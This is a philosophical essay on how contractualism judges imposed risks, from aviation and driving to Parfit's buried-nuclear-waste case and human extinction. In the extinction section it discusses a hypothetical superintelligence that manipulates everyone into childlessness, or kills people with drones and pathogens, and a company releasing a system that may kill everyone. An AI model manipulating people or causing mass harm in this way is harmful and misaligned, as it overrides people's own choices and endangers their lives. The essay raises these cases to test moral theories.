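Aaron James agrees that if we judge by outcomes, "complaints of death will always carry the day". He recommends judging by prospects, but denies that this turns contractualism into John Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Harsanyi asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone, whereas an ex ante contractualist considers people who know their own circumstances. Jeb knows that he doesn't fly, so we cannot average his prospects with a passenger's.

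Ordinary aviation is permissible when judged this way, because a 1 in a million chance of injury is a smaller burden than never being able to fly. But suppose a lower flight route would save each of a billion passengers ten dollars and give each of a hundred farmers a 1 in 10 chance of death. Someone who adds up benefits might accept ten expected deaths to save ten billion dollars, but an ex ante contractualist would not, because no passenger's ten dollars matters as much as a farmer's 1 in 10 chance of death. Fried's charge is therefore strong when everyone has the same prospects and much weaker when some people have little to gain and a lot to lose.

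James Lenman tries to combine prospects with outcomes. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver kills a child who has run into the road. Lenman thinks the driver must be able to justify his conduct to the parents even after the death, but that the parents must allow for what he knew at the time. They can demand that he took reasonable precautions. This standard permits careful driving and well-regulated flying, and forbids carelessness in both.

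Lenman also requires a policy to be acceptable to every person at every time, which matters in two of Frances Kamm's cases. Kamm would let a town's ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she would not let the town commit its drivers in advance never to brake for a pedestrian when five patients would die as a result of braking. A pedestrian in front of the ambulance can object that the driver is taking no reasonable precaution against killing her. On Lenman's view, her objection makes the policy unacceptable even if she agreed to it earlier.

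Fried replies that if the parents must judge the driver by what he knew, their point of view adds nothing to judging by prospects. But if their grief can make careful driving wrong, no driver can know beforehand whether he is acting wrongly.

She also asks how much precaution is reasonable. In her example, a city building a stadium can expect four passers-by to die if it spends $1 million on safety, two if it spends $10 million, and one if it spends $50 billion. No amount would reduce the expected deaths to zero. If "reasonable" means doing everything that would save a life, nobody can build anything. Otherwise, contractualists must say how much precaution is enough, and Fried suspects that they will decide by weighing total costs against total benefits.

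Contractualists could instead make the trade-off by comparing one person's expected gain with another's loss, but the result is not obviously better. Suppose a million people pass the site and 100,000 spectators must pay for its safety. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million costs each spectator $90 and lowers each passer-by's risk of death by 2 in a million. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, that reduction is worth $20 to each passer-by. The precaution is worth $20 million in total and costs only $9 million, yet these contractualists would side with the spectators, because each spectator would lose $90 and each passer-by would gain only $20.

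Ex post contractualists can also answer Frick's complaint that they make one child's objection depend on what happens to others. If the risks are independent, it isn't true that another child would have died had this one survived. What counts on the ex post view is that we know, when we choose the policy, that it will kill someone. Ex post contractualists can also separate the reason an action is wrong from the reason to decide against it. The action is wrong because it will in fact kill someone whose complaint is stronger than anyone else's, and we ought to decide against it because we know this.

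This permits a single careful drive to work, because we don't know that it will kill anyone and can discount a bystander's complaint. It still seems to forbid a national policy of letting people drive. A total ban would also lead to deaths, for instance among patients who need an ambulance, and their complaints would be as strong as a bystander's. That helps to justify emergency journeys, but not holiday trips.

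Endörfer argues that ex post contractualism is less prohibitive than its critics assume. He limits its stricter demands to foreseeable harms, and treats a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it. He also describes this as near certainty that someone will be harmed, but such odds, like those in Steuwer's California case, leave a good chance that nobody will be. In Jeb's case, the harm from aviation is foreseeable by either standard. Endörfer thinks a principle that requires compensation may be a defensible compromise between unregulated flying and a full ban.

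### Two drivers

Another defence of driving is that motorists treat one another fairly because they all impose similar risks. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, uses this idea to explain when someone who injures another person should be liable. Under his paradigm of reciprocity, liability depends only on how much risk the two parties imposed on each other and whether the injurer had an excuse. He contrasts this with a paradigm of reasonableness, which assigns liability by a utilitarian calculation. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later based reciprocity on Kantian principles. Under reciprocity, two ordinary motorists have no claim on each other for an accident that neither could have avoided, but Jeb has a claim against the airline because he never endangered its passengers.

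Fletcher discusses who should pay for an injury, not whether the activity is permissible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a condition for imposing the risk at all. He starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Exchanging risks may help make a system equitable, but Hansson also requires that the exposed person benefit from the system.

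Imagine that Maria and Tom are the only drivers on a road. Driving is worth 5 units to each of them. Each one's driving gives the other a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and death would be a loss of 10,000 units, so each has an expected loss of 1 unit. Each has an expected gain of 5 − 1 = 4 units if both drive, and 0 if neither does. An ex ante contractualist would let them drive, and their driving meets both Fletcher's standard and Hansson's. An ex post contractualist who discounts unlikely harms could agree, since the chance that either dies is only about 2 in 10,000.

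Now suppose that driving is worth only 0.5 to each of them. They still impose the same risk on each other, but each now has an expected net benefit of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Both would be better off if neither drove, so either could reasonably reject a principle that lets them drive. An equal exchange of risks is therefore not enough to justify driving.

### What changes when the exchange breaks down

Suppose driving is again worth 5 to each of them, but Maria drives a heavy lorry that triples the risk to Tom. She can still expect 4, but he can now expect only 5 − 3 = 2. Tom has no complaint that would support a total ban on driving, because a ban would leave him worse off too. He does have a complaint if a speed limit would bring his expected loss back down to 1 and reduce what Maria can expect by 1, leaving him with 4 and her with 3. Tom loses 2 without the limit, which is more than the 1 Maria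 loses with it, so she should slow down. If she would lose 3 with the limit, her complaint would be stronger, even though the risks they impose on each other would be just as unequal.

A woman born in 2060 cannot expose people who died before her birth to a risk of injury. If a risk were fair only when people exposed one another to it equally, no risk they imposed on her could be fair, however much she gained from it.

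If Tom walks everywhere and gets nothing from Maria's driving, he can expect to lose 1 while she gains 5. Hansson's condition forbids this, but an ex ante contractualist would still permit it if the only alternative were a ban, because Maria would lose more from a ban than Tom would from her driving. The contractualist would not permit it if ten people drove past Tom's house and he were the only person they endangered. The ten risks all fall on Tom, so we may add them up to an expected loss of 10. That is more than the 5 each driver would lose under a ban, and we may not add up losses to separate people.

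Fried thinks that judging each risk in isolation is hard to defend, but says that contractualists have not settled which activities to count together or over what period. This matters for later-born people, who inherit roads, medicines and knowledge without giving anything back. Such benefits count in favour of a risk only if they depend on taking it. A vaccine from 1950 cannot help justify a danger that someone creates in 2026 if people in 2060 would have had the vaccine anyway. If we counted every inherited benefit together, one generation could excuse its recklessness by pointing to what an earlier generation had left.

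Maria and Tom may also be able to avoid the risk by taking a train. Scanlon distinguishes two reasons this could matter. On the Forfeiture View, a person who knowingly accepts a risk gives up her complaint about what follows. On the Value of Choice view, which Scanlon prefers, her complaint depends on whether she had good enough options. Fried points out that people can avoid almost any risk if they give up enough, so we still have to ask how much we can reasonably expect them to give up. Jeb, by contrast, had no warning of the debris. Later-born people have no choice about risks that others take before their birth. Earlier people can leave them warnings and means of protection, but these help only if there is time to use them.

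Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer discusses, would permit commercial aviation if airlines take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Endörfer doubts that an ex ante contractualist can explain why Jeb should be compensated for his actual injury. Suppose $1 million would make up for the loss of an arm. An airline could promise that sum to each of the ten expected victims, or pay one dollar in advance to each of the ten million people at risk. Both schemes cost about $10 million and give each person an expected payment of one dollar. Yet under the second scheme, it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that the dollar was his compensation.

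An ex ante contractualist can reply that money is worth more to someone who has lost his arm and his income, so the promise of $1 million gives everyone better prospects. This supports insurance for injuries that money can relieve, but not for death, because nobody can compensate the person who dies. People today could set up a fund for people born later who are injured and survive, but after an extinction nobody would be left to receive the money.

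### Gain without exchange

If the exchange of risks itself justified driving, we would have to treat later-born people in one of two unsatisfactory ways. We could exclude them because they cannot impose risks on us in return, but then they could not object even to a deadly risk that brought them no benefit. Or we could follow Fletcher and treat every risk to them as one-sided. Then, if only reciprocal risks were permissible, we could not build a bridge that might one day injure someone born later, even if the bridge made her life much better.

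Contractualists avoid both results if they justify driving by what each person stands to gain and lose, compared with the alternatives. Maria and Tom may drive because both gain from it and nobody has a stronger complaint that an available restriction would answer. Their equal exposure helps to explain why both gain, but the justification doesn't depend on it. For the woman born in 2060, we can ask what she gains from the risky activity, how much danger it exposes her to, and what other people would lose if they took a safer course. A risk can sometimes be justified to someone who gains nothing from it, since ex ante contractualists let one driver pass Tom's house even though Tom doesn't benefit. But the less the woman gains, the more her complaint depends on the size of the risk alone.

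Fried thinks that discounting biases this comparison against later-born people, because an activity is unlikely to harm any particular one of them, whereas the people who benefit today are more certain of their interests. This is a serious problem for independent risks such as falling debris, where a large population can make each person's risk tiny even when several deaths are almost certain. It is less serious for a shared risk. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that everyone alive in 2060 will die, each of them faces a 1 in 100 chance of death, however many of them there are.

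## Buried nuclear waste: people who owe their existence to the risky policy

When we compare what the woman born in 2060 would gain and lose under different principles, we assume that she would exist under all of them. Derek Parfit showed that this is often false. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) quotes in full his Risky Policy case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a community must choose between two energy policies. Both are completely safe for at least three centuries, but the risky one buries nuclear waste in places where an earthquake could happen after that. It also gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next hundred years, and the community chooses it. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people, all born after the leak, an incurable disease. The disease has no effect until it kills them at about 40, and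 their lives are worth living.

The community seems to have wronged these people by gambling with their lives for a small gain. Yet if it had chosen the safe policy, none of them would have lived. This is the non-identity problem, which arises when a policy determines who is born, so that the people who suffer from it would not have existed without it.

### How an energy policy changes who is born

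Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. A policy that changes the standard of living also changes whom people marry and when they conceive. A growing share of people therefore owe their existence to the policy, and Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries everyone in the community would. He asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

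Some carelessness harms future people without changing who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. Checking the tank would probably not have changed who was born in the meantime, so the same people would have lived and escaped the leak. They therefore have an ordinary complaint against the technician.

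The victims of the Risky Policy can't complain that it made them worse off, because they would never have existed without it. If a person's life is worth living, it isn't worse for her than never having existed, even if it ends at 40. Parfit leaves open whether we can benefit someone by causing her to exist. If we can, the community benefited the victims by choosing the policy.

This is a problem for any test that relies on individual complaints. Suppose a full life has a well-being of 10, a life that ends at 40 has a well-being of 5, and the safe policy would lower each present person's well-being by 0.1. If the same people lived under both policies, each victim would have a complaint of 5 against the risky policy, fifty times as strong as anyone's complaint against the safe one. But the victims would not exist under the safe policy, so they have no level of well-being under it and lose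 nothing by comparison. The only complaints left are the present people's complaints of 0.1 against the safe policy, so under such a test the community may bury the waste.

A utilitarian can condemn the risky policy without finding anyone it made worse off, because she compares the total well-being of the two populations. Parfit suggests a narrower principle: if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse when those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. Contractualists cannot reject a policy on these grounds, because the personal-reasons restriction excludes appeals to the value of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit later urged them to drop the restriction and let living people appeal to impartial reasons to care about everyone's well-being. The theory might then converge with rule consequentialism,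 which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results.

Utilitarians also face a difficulty. Hurley and Weinberg argue in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that theories concerned only with bringing about the best outcome cannot explain why the victims themselves seem to have been wronged.

### Kumar's answer

Rahul Kumar proposed a contractualist answer in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) and applied it to the Risky Policy in his 2018 article. He first distinguishes being wronged from being harmed. Suppose a driver speeds past you while you are teaching your daughter to ride a bicycle. Nobody gets hurt, but the driver has still wronged you both, because he didn't drive as you were entitled to expect. If he had harmed either of you, that might have affected what he owed you afterwards.

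Kumar holds that general principles determine these entitlements, and that we assess those principles from standpoints. On his account, a standpoint counts if it fits someone who exists, has existed or will probably exist, and if the principle has implications for people in that position. "Someone living near the waste centuries from now" qualifies, although nobody yet knows who that will be.

Kumar then compares the complaints ex ante. Someone living near the waste has a strong reason not to want a fatal disease at 40. The community wants the risky policy because its members would live a little better for a century. Unless the danger is extremely small, people in the later standpoint can reject a principle that permits the burial. Whoever turns out to occupy that standpoint can then say that the community wronged her, even if the waste never leaks.

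Kumar argues that the policy put these people at risk even though they would not have existed without it, because risk depends on what we know and on the class of people we compare someone with. A man's risk of going bald before 50, for instance, is the proportion of relevantly similar men who do. Kumar also imagines a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice, and the child is healthy. If they had waited, they would have had a different child. Kumar thinks they still put their child at risk and were lucky, even if tests later show that the child never carried a dangerous mutation.

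Kumar resists saying that burying the waste is wrong but wrongs nobody, because we usually give duties owed to particular people priority over other considerations. If duties to later generations were impersonal, a government would have some excuse for putting living workers' jobs ahead of protecting later people from climate change.

In a 2021 reply quoted in Martin's *Navigating Nonidentity* (2024), Scanlon also said that people who live in very bad conditions because of a policy might well have an objection, even if they would not have existed without it. He added that he had no worked-out view.

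### Hare and Finneron-Burns

In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) argues against what he calls moral actualism, the view that only effects on actual people determine whether an act is right. He argues that this view can make an act's moral status depend on whether anyone performs it. Suppose a couple could conceive a child whose whole life would be agony. If they do, the child is actual and its suffering makes the act wrong. If they don't, no such child exists, and an actualist has to say that conceiving it would not have been wrong.

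Scanlon requires justification only to actual people, and before the community chooses a policy, it is not settled who those people will be. But the community can ask in advance what anyone living near the waste would have reason to reject.

Hare proposes that we can have obligations to people under a description, such as "my future child", whoever that turns out to be. Parfit had already considered this idea, using the case of a 14-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. In one sense her decision was worse for "her child", but Parfit compares this with saying that a general always makes his side the winning side. That could be true because the general wins his battles or because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose, and only the first shows military skill.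 Similarly, if the girl waits, she gives "her child" a better start by having a different child, which does nothing for the one she would have had at 14.

Martin points out that Hare, unlike Kumar, does not claim that the particular child who is born has been wronged. This makes Hare's position easier to defend but less useful to a contractualist, because it implies that the community should not bury the waste but not that the people who die from it have any complaint of their own.

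Finneron-Burns argues that contractualism avoids the non-identity problem, and Martin counts her as a supporter of Kumar's approach. She defines actual people as those who will certainly exist and possible people as those whose existence depends on our choices. The victims of the Risky Policy are therefore possible people when the community decides, and a theory that protected only actual people would ignore them. Martin reports that she also argues against attributing to a standpoint an interest in coming into existence. If we did, the victims might object to the safe policy because it would have prevented their birth.

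### Is the complaint the victim's own?

Martin thinks Kumar's approach could mean either of two things, both of which conflict with contractualism. It could mean that the standpoint itself has a reason to reject the policy. But only people have reasons, and Scanlon introduced standpoints to help us estimate the reasons of people we don't know. If we learn that a particular employee's reasons are very different from those of most employees, we should use hers instead. Likewise, once we know that the victims would not have existed under the safe policy, we should stop assuming they can complain that the risky policy made them worse off.

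Alternatively, the victim herself may have the reason, though it concerns how the policy affects people of her type. Martin objects that this is not a reason on her own behalf, so it violates the personal-reasons restriction. Suppose a health service can fund only one of two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B but costs more, and no patient is medically suited to both. A patient whom only B can help wants the service to choose B, even though we could say that "the future patient" does worse under B. It would be strange for her to object that somebody else would have done better on A.

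This example is less damaging to Kumar than it looks. The patient who needs B exists whichever treatment the service funds, and she would be left in pain if it chose A. If the leak's victims had never existed, nobody would be left in pain or deprived of anything as a result. Martin accepts Finneron-Burns's view that people cannot object to a principle on the grounds that it would have prevented their existence. Describing the patient more narrowly therefore reveals an opposing interest, while describing the victims more narrowly only removes their comparative complaint. Martin's central point still holds, because a victim who compares herself with the people who would have lived instead is not saying that the policy made her own life worse.

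Kumar could reply that ignorance justifies the general description. If we don't know which treatment would help a patient, we should consider her prospects under both, and choosing B leaves her with a higher risk of not getting effective help. Martin agrees about the patient, because she is a real person who, for all we know, might belong to either group. But Martin denies that this reasoning applies to distant generations, since there is no one who, for all we know, might live under either policy. Kumar has to assume that occupying a position is enough to make a general reason one's own. The cases he describes make this substantial assumption attractive but don't prove it.

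Katz (2018), in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem*, agrees with Kumar that contractualists get around the problem by deliberating about general principles. But he thinks this shows only that burying the waste is impersonally wrong, and he denies that it wrongs the particular people who suffer from it. If Katz is right, the community still ought not to bury the waste, though Kumar loses his argument for giving duties to later people the same priority as duties to the living. Martin suspects that an impersonal version of contractualism would no longer be Scanlon's theory.

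Contractualists might instead drop the comparison with the other policy. Dying at 40 from someone else's waste is terrible, whatever would have happened otherwise, and the victim can object to it on her own behalf. Martin thinks this approach deserves more attention and lists Suikkanen among its defenders. It seems more convincing when a policy kills people than when it only leaves them less well off than others would have been. But it is hard to say how strong the victim's complaint is, because contractualists usually measure a loss against what the person would have had under another principle, and under the other policy she would not have existed.

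Kumar argues that someone can wrong you by exposing you to an unjustified risk even if you benefit and have no regrets, so people who are glad to be alive may still have a complaint. The man whom the airline turned away because of his skin colour is presumably glad that he missed the crash, but he can still object to how the airline treated him. Parfit makes a related point when he says that if he were the 14-year-old's son, he could agree that it would have been better if his mother had waited, without having to regret his own existence.

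These replies show that a person can be glad of an outcome and still have a complaint, but they do not establish that the leak victim has one. The airline passenger was himself insulted, whereas the leak victim can point only to how the community treated people in her position, so she still needs an answer to Martin.

### Whose prospects should we measure?

Ex ante contractualists have a further difficulty. If nobody's identity is settled when the community decides, whose prospects should they measure?

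*If contractualism, then AMF*, a post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities that ranks charities by contractualist standards, argues that any particular future person has a minute chance of existing and therefore a minute claim to our help. According to the post, a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, which allows 7 × 10¹⁷ possible pairings for a single couple. Suppose the couple will have exactly one child, and an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of killing that child. If every pairing is equally likely, the child from any particular pairing has a 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹ chance of being born and then killed by the system. Almost any burden on a living person outweighs that child's complaint, and the individualist restriction forbids adding it to the complaints of the other possible children.

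The result barely depends on how dangerous the system is. Even if it were certain to kill the child, each possible child's complaint would be discounted to 1 in 7 × 10¹⁷. A developer could then ignore the certain death of everybody born after the release, as long as nobody knew who they would be.

A commenter on the post compared possible children with one person's possible futures. What you eat and what happens to you this year will shape who you are next year, and each exact version of you is very improbable, but nobody concludes that your claim to protection next year is tiny. The commenter thought that the claims of your possible future selves should add up to one person's claim, and that the same should hold for the people who might be born.

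A defender of the post answered that all your future selves are numerically the same person, whereas different possible children are different people. This is a good answer to the analogy, but it doesn't explain why a developer should owe justification only to people it can already identify. The reader also pointed out that the argument would imply that we should neglect climate change, because each particular person it would harm later is unlikely to exist.

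Rethink Priorities rejects the proposal, which it associates with Hare, that we owe justification to future people "whoever they happen to be". It argues that contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, and most people don't care about justifying themselves to people in the far future. This argument is weak because many people don't care about justifying themselves to distant strangers alive today either, and because Scanlon's theory concerns what we have reason to value, which may differ from what most of us do value.

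Measuring the risk from a standpoint gives a very different result. Someone born in 2050 would face a 1 in 100 chance of being killed by the system, however unlikely it was that she in particular would be born. This measure doesn't add up separate people's losses, because only one of the couple's possible children will occupy the standpoint.

We have to limit which descriptions we may use. "The child whom the risky vaccine will fail" also describes a position, and anyone who occupies it is certain to die. If ex ante contractualists accepted that description, they would be judging by outcomes. Kumar's account of risk suggests a limit, since he requires us to define the comparison class by facts we can know when we decide. We can know that someone will be born in 2050, but not whom the vaccine will fail.

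Steuwer's version of the ex ante view has more trouble here. He disallows the description "the Californian whom the ball will hit" because it picks out different people in different outcomes, but so does "someone born in 2050". Taken strictly, his rule seems to leave everyone conceived after the decision without a complaint.

Judging the policies by their outcomes doesn't remove the difficulty, because even once the leak has happened and its victims are particular people, they would still not have existed under the safe policy. An ex post contractualist could object that the worst-off person under the risky policy is worse off than the worst-off person under the safe one. But these are different people, so the contractualist also has to answer Martin's objection.

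### A woman born in 2050

Suppose a company releases an AI system in 2026 that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone in 2080. By 2050 the system has changed where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A woman born that year dies at 30 when the system kills everyone. The company could argue that she has no complaint, because she would never have existed without the release. She probably wouldn't have, but the same may not be true of everybody her age, because Parfit allows a century or two for a policy to change who everyone is.

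If Kumar is right, the company's defence fails. Before the release, it could foresee that people would be born in 2050 and that the system might kill them. If such a person would otherwise live to 80, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 50 years is an expected loss of half a year. Her complaint is stronger than that of a customer who would lose a convenience, but perhaps weaker than that of a patient whose risk of dying soon would rise by several percentage points if the company waited. The company can also count the system's benefits to people born in 2050. If the system gives them more than half a year of extra healthy life that a safer course would not, their prospects are better with the release. But the company cannot count their existence as a benefit, because someone will occupy the standpoint of a person born in 2050 whether or not it releases the system.

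If Martin is right, the woman born in 2050 may have no comparative complaint of her own, but other people can still object for themselves. A girl born in 2025 exists whatever the company decides. The system would kill her at 55, and she can object to that risk without relying on Kumar's argument. If she can reasonably reject the principle that permits the release, the release is wrong, and the woman born in 2050 is protected as well. The company may also act wrongly later. If it skips a safety check in 2070 that would have revealed the fault, it acts like Parfit's technician, and the woman's existence doesn't depend on that decision because she is already 20.

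The non-identity problem therefore matters most when the danger arrives only after everyone now alive has died. Rethink Priorities concedes that a high enough risk of extinction from AI could give existing people strong claims, but treats the improbability of each future person's existence as decisive if the risk affects no one alive today. On Kumar's view, a system that was safe for 150 years and then had a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone would still face a serious complaint from the standpoint of the people alive at that time.

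## Human extinction: those who would die and those who would never be born

An AI system that killed everyone would also prevent every birth that would have followed. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that about 500 trillion more people would live if our species lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and an average life of 100 years. Many people think the loss of those lives would be the worst thing about extinction, but it is hard to see who would have a complaint about it.

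Scanlon requires justification only to people who exist at some time. The people whom the buried waste kills do exist, because of the policy that endangers them, whereas human extinction prevents later people from existing. If an AI system kills everyone in 2027, nobody will be born in 2050 to object.

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, so we can't avoid the difficulty by pointing to the number of deaths.

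### Four reasons against extinction

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote Finneron-Burns's argument against counting the people who would never be born. On her view, to wrong someone is to fail to take their interests into account. When we test a principle that allows us not to create a person, we ask what burdens people would bear if we followed it. The person we didn't create would never exist, and so would bear no burden. Finneron-Burns adds, following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, that existence is not an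 interest, because a person must exist before having any interests.

She also worries about what would follow if possible people did have such complaints. Almost anything we do affects who is born, so if we gave enough weight to the good of existing, a couple who stayed late at a party could wrong the child they would otherwise have conceived that night.

The personal-reasons restriction excludes the loss of civilisation as such. A composer can still complain that her own life would lose much of its point if nobody would ever hear her work. That complaint is about how the loss affects her, so it belongs with the psychological harms.

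Pain and death are the easiest to account for. Everyone the system kills can object to being killed, just as she could if she were the only victim. It makes little difference if death is instantaneous and painless, because someone with plans for next year has a strong reason to want to be alive then, even if she would never know she had died. Epicureans, however, hold that death cannot harm the person who dies, and Torres notes that people's judgements of an instantaneous extinction may depend on whether they agree.

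Of the two accepted reasons, only psychological trauma distinguishes extinction from other disasters. Torres points out that people in trouble often comfort one another by saying it isn't the end of the world, and that this would be no comfort if it were. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if we knew extinction was imminent, many of us would become despondent and detached from much of what gives our lives value. The philosopher Toby Handfield similarly holds that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations.

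These harms depend on people knowing what is coming. If a system killed everyone overnight without warning, no one would have time to despair. Each victim would then have the same complaint as if the system had killed only her.

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the larger one would also destroy humanity's future. Finneron-Burns's contractualism does not support that ranking. The last 1 per cent have grave complaints about being killed, but no graver than those of the other 99 per cent. If the smaller war left its survivors in misery for decades, their complaints could even be stronger than complaints about being killed.

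### A world that stops having children

Torres imagines a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, that convinces everyone of the philosopher David Benatar's view that coming into existence is always a net harm. Everyone then freely decides not to have children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. Finneron-Burns holds that nobody can reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it has no involuntary negative effects on the interests of current people. If so, nobody in Torres's case acts wrongly by remaining childless, even though humanity goes extinct.

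That condition is hard to meet. The last children born would grow old with nobody younger to nurse them, grow their food or keep the power on. They would have had no say in this, since they were infants or unborn when everyone else decided. Torres reports that Benatar himself thinks life for the final generation might be so miserable that creating some further people could be justified to make extinction more gradual.

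It seems more reasonable for those last children to demand preparations that might help them, such as stockpiled medicine and automated farms, than to reject a principle that leaves everyone free to have no children. The alternative would make some people become parents against their will, and a woman forced through a pregnancy and years of child-rearing has a very serious complaint.

The word "freely" matters too. The superintelligence in Torres's example is extraordinarily good at social manipulation, although Torres assumes that its arguments are good. If it succeeded by playing on people's fears, they could object that it had taken the decision away from them. If it secretly made everyone infertile, nobody would die early, but anyone who wanted a child would lose something very important to them. Contractualists can therefore condemn some extinctions in which nobody is killed.

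Torres also describes a violent version, in which the system attacks with drones or engineered pathogens while undermining farming, finance and government. More than eight billion people would die. Each of them could reject a principle that allowed a developer to cause this for profit, and their complaints would not depend on whether anyone would have been born afterwards.

### Could someone object to never being born?

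Beard and Kaczmarek think that contractualists have ruled out the unborn too quickly. They discuss several ways to include them, one of which relies on Kumar's point that a careless driver can wrong people he doesn't hit. If we can fail to consider someone's interests without harming her, perhaps we can also do so without her ever existing. Finneron-Burns replies that only actual people can occupy a standpoint, and that the people the driver misses are real whatever happens.

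Another approach treats never existing as equal in value to a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person. On the ten-point scale used for the vaccines, someone who misses out on a full and healthy life would then lose 10 points, as much as anyone can lose by dying. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this approach because it leads to what they call ethical paralysis. Whatever principle we adopted, countless people who would have existed under some other principle could complain of a total loss.

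Beard and Kaczmarek's own proposal draws on an article by Parfit that was published after his death in 2017. Parfit held that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than not existing. If she had never existed, she would have had no level of well-being to compare with her life, but we can still say that only one of the two outcomes contains a life that is good for her. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that if we choose the outcome in which she never exists, we fail to give her a benefit, even though we don't impose a burden on her.

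Beard and Kaczmarek argue that failing to benefit someone can count as a reason for rejecting a principle, because avoiding burdens is at most half of what a person's interests involve. When the same people exist whatever we do, it hardly matters whether we say that a principle burdens someone or denies her a benefit. The distinction becomes important only when our choice affects who exists, and they think Finneron-Burns begs the question by requiring a burden in just those cases.

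They also appeal to the opposite case, in which a couple could conceive a child whose life would be so full of suffering that it would be bad for her. Most of us think the couple would wrong her by conceiving her, although she would otherwise have had no level of well-being. So it can't be true that the good or bad of a life never counts when it comes from being brought into existence.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only the suffering child would exist to object. If we follow a principle that permits creating her, she can object to it, but if we follow one that permits not creating a happy child, no such child exists. A contractualist who thinks we owe justification only to people who exist at some time therefore has a reason to treat the two cases differently. To overcome this, Beard and Kaczmarek have to let someone reject a principle from the standpoint of an outcome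 in which nobody follows it. They accept this, and say that we should consider the interests of the person in the outcome where she lives and is glad to be alive. The main dispute is whether a person can object to a principle from an outcome in which nobody follows it.

### What such claims would cost

Accepting that people can have a claim to be brought into existence would extend Scanlon's theory to merely possible people, whom he left out. It might also weaken our reason to care about justification, since mutual recognition is impossible with someone who never exists.

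Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest a way to limit the practical problem, which is to give claims to exist less priority than the claims of people who exist anyway. Suppose that a full life is worth 10 units to the person who lives it, and that we multiply a claim to exist by a fraction *k*. A couple would each lose 2 units by having a child they don't want. For the couple to be permitted to stay childless, the child's claim, 10*k*, must not be greater than 2, so *k* can be at most 0.2.

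Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 100. Someone who would be born only if humanity survived has a claim of at most 0.01 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.02 against that risk. A living person who would lose half a full life has a complaint of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The individualist restriction forbids adding the unborn person's 0.02 to anyone else's, so it doesn't matter whether there would be a thousand such people or 500 trillion. These claims would therefore give very little support to people who want the size of the future to count heavily against extinction, unless contractualists also stopped comparing complaints one at a time.

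A larger *k* would change the result. Beard and Kaczmarek note that many people think nobody should ever have to become a parent unwillingly, and this may have less to do with lost well-being than with a person's right to decide. If we valued that right at 8 units, *k* could be as high as 0.8 and the claim against the extinction risk could reach 0.08. But then a couple who would find a third child only mildly inconvenient, and who don't mind much either way, might wrong that child by stopping at two, which hardly anybody believes.

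Potential people's claims to exist would matter most where no living person objects to extinction, as in the world where people freely stop having children. There, the claims would count directly against the freedom not to have children, which makes the case seem acceptable. Beard and Kaczmarek do not say their arguments could force an unwilling contractualist to accept such claims. They think a contractualist may deny that potential people have claims on us, but does not have to.

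### Humanity as something worth keeping

In a 2017 article that Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, Johann Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that we have no reason to prevent extinction just so that more happy people can live. He defends what John Broome called the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse in itself. He supports it partly with Broome's example of road safety. When we save someone's life by improving a road, her descendants may have far more well-being in total than she does, yet we ignore them when we decide whether the improvement is worth its cost.

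Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest that we ignore the descendants because we know too little about how their lives will go to evaluate them. They add that neutrality would not justify leaving out all the descendants, because it applies only to good lives, and some of them will have bad ones. If we counted the bad lives and ignored the good ones, adding a population much like our own would make the world worse, which Parfit called an absurd conclusion.

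Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its usefulness. He points to people's capacities for complex language and rational thought, their sensitivity to moral reasons, their art and science, and their sense of history. We respond to such value by cherishing and protecting what has it, which we can do without wanting more of it. Frick can therefore say that we should care whether humanity lasts without saying that we should create as many people as possible.

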